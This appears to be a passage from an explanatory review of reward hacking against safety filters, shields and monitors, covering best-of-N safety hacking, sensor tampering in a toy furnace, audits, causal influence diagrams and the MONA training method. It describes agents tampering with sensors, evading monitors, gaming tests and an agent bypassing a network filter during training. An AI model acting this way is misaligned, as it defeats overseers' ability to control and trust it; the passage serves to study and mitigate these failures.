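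In their simplest experiment, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass it, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers have a true quality of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. The rate of safety hacking among accepted answers was 0.023 with a single answer, close to the 0.025 that the proportions imply, and rose to 0.9996 with 8,192 answers.

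The filter was equally accurate in both cases. With 8,192 answers, about 3,200 safe ones pass, and their highest score is around 1.5. Only about 80 unsafe ones pass, but their scores vary so much more that their highest is around 2.6. The highest-scoring answer that passes is therefore almost always unsafe.

Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however rare the filter's errors are. If a fraction ε of all answers is unsafe, passes the filter and scores higher than every safe answer, the probability of choosing an unsafe one is at least

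1 − (1 − ε)^N

For ε = 0.01, this probability is 63% with 100 answers and 99% with 500. Making the filter ten times as accurate only raises the number of answers needed to reach the same probability about tenfold.

The effect was smaller with real language models. The researchers took 714 harmful requests from public test sets and generated 256 answers to each with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, checked the answers, and a separate classifier served as the standard for which were unsafe. The rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model it fell to 6.8%, although the answers and the filter's decisions were the same. Whether more search makes such a system less safe therefore depends on how the reward model ranks the wrongly accepted answers against the safe ones. The percentages are approximate because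 the classifier makes mistakes.

Limiting how far the selection can depart from a random choice among the accepted answers caps the rate at a level that does not rise with N. But this limit cannot remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter. With the second reward model, it gave a rate of 8.7%, worse than picking the best answer.

### Few tests on shielded agents

This experiment selects from finished answers and does not train an agent. Few published studies appear to test whether agents learn to game a shield or a constraint. Studies of shields usually count violations in a simulator that matches the shield's model. For example, Pranger and Könighofer compute their shield from a model generated from the same grid world, so their agents apparently had no way to make what the shield checks differ from what happens.

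Theoretical work often makes the same assumption. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not prevent an agent from learning the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the filter keeps the agent in the safe set. An agent that successfully manipulated the filter's readings would undermine that assumption.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes a test of whether constraints learned from an expert prevent an agent from exploiting its reward. The agent should drive clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it drives onto a golden tile. The test does not cover whether the reward leads the agent to exploit errors in the constraints.

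Of these experiments, the one with the blocked camera comes closest to showing an agent gaming a safety layer, because the camera ends the run when a limit is reached. It is a toy problem, so the evidence that shielded agents would game their sensors comes mainly from their incentive to do so and from reward hacking in other settings.

### Sensors out of reach and independent audits

The most direct remedy is a measurement that the agent can change only by changing the hazard. For the furnace, this sets t to 0 and the heat to 1. In the *Seaquest* experiment with shields, the safety layer read the oxygen supply from the simulator's internal state, so the agent could change the reading only by using or replenishing oxygen. On a physical furnace, the designer could mount a second thermometer where the agent's equipment cannot affect it.

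This blocks only one of the routes. The agent can still cause harm that no sensor measures, or choose the operating mode in which a tamper-proof thermometer is least accurate. Separation can also fail. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter, even though the reward signal already penalised such behaviour.

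An independent audit compares the monitored quantity with the hazard itself. Suppose an inspector checks a fraction p of the furnace's runs with a separate instrument, and the agent loses F points if the inspector finds tampering. Tampering earns an average of 2 − pF points and honesty earns 1, so tampering scores worse if pF is greater than 1. If 5% of runs are inspected, the penalty must exceed 20 points. If the agent can reduce the chance of discovery to 1%, the penalty must exceed 100 points.

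Using an audit in training can make the audit less reliable. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary reinforcement learning against a monitor may teach an advanced agent to avoid detection instead of the unwanted behaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models on their written reasoning, because such training would put pressure on them to conceal their intentions. An audit that is not used in training avoids this pressure. It does not deter the agent, but it can show the designer that the monitored quantity has stopped tracking the hazard, as the separate tests did for the programming agent.

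The auditor also has to be free to report what it finds. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it also says OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on non-public information. It therefore advises against treating the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

### Finding the incentive before training

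A designer can look for incentives to tamper by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show how the agent's actions, the state of the world and the rewards affect one another. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. For the furnace, arrows run from tampering to the reading and from the reading to the safety layer, which determines how much heat the agent can produce and therefore how much reward it gets. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the reading.

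Any shield that blocks actions that would increase the agent's reward gives the agent an incentive to manipulate the sensor reading. The reward formula doesn't have to mention the sensor, because the shield uses the reading to decide which actions to allow, and those actions affect the reward. The incentive disappears if the agent can't influence the sensor, or if the reward peaks inside the safe range, where the shield doesn't block the agent.

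The analysis requires no training runs or examples of tampering, but it covers only the connections the designer has drawn in the diagram. If nobody knows that the furnace's exhaust also cools the thermometer, that connection will be missing. An agent with an incentive to tamper also may not find a way to act on it.

### Training without multi-step incentives

Tampering often takes place in one step and pays off in a later one. Farquhar and colleagues use this in a training method called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). An ordinary agent learns to choose actions that maximise the present reward plus all expected future rewards. A MONA agent learns to maximise only

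present reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a learned model or a fixed formula, but the estimate must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

Suppose the furnace agent decides whether to tamper in the first step and sets the heat in the second. An ordinary agent tampers, losing 1 in the first step to gain 3 in the second. Unless the overseer approves of tampering, a MONA agent counts only the loss in the first step, so it chooses t = 0 and then a heat of 1. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove the general result that a MONA agent has control incentives only over present states and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has them over all future ones.

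In experiments, MONA prevented the hacking in all three environments. The MONA agent did not block the camera. In the programming task, it earned a lower measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on the separate tests. In the loan task, it came close to the highest accuracy possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no noticeable effect on its decisions. The MONA agent received the same feedback at each step as the ordinary agent, and nobody had to detect the hacking.

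The method has several limits.

- It does not prevent hacking within a single step. If the furnace agent can cool the thermometer and raise the heat in one action, it again chooses t = 2 and h = 3. The programming agent could still write a program that works only for the listed tests.
- The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look good to the overseer.
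- Hacking returns if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers based the approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the model. The agent learned to pass the nationality on to that copy.
- The agent may perform worse, because it cannot learn a good long-term strategy whose value the overseer fails to recognise.

Long-term performance depends on the quality of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval on the grid with the camera, the agent had to take more future steps into account to solve the task, which also made the hack more likely. Even with large errors, the agent solved the task without blocking the camera at an intermediate number of steps, but a designer would have to find that number. The researchers intended the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate. For the systems of early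 2025, they preferred better monitoring.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, keep the agent's long-term planning and filter its experience instead. Before the agent learns from a new step, the method forecasts how training would proceed with and without it. It scores both forecasts using a fixed estimate of the return, based on what the agent has learned so far, and can leave the step out if learning from it would lower the score. In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks with different kinds of hacks, this reduced reward hacking while the agents continued to improve at the intended task. Because the estimate is learned, it must be accurate enough for the method to detect a hack.
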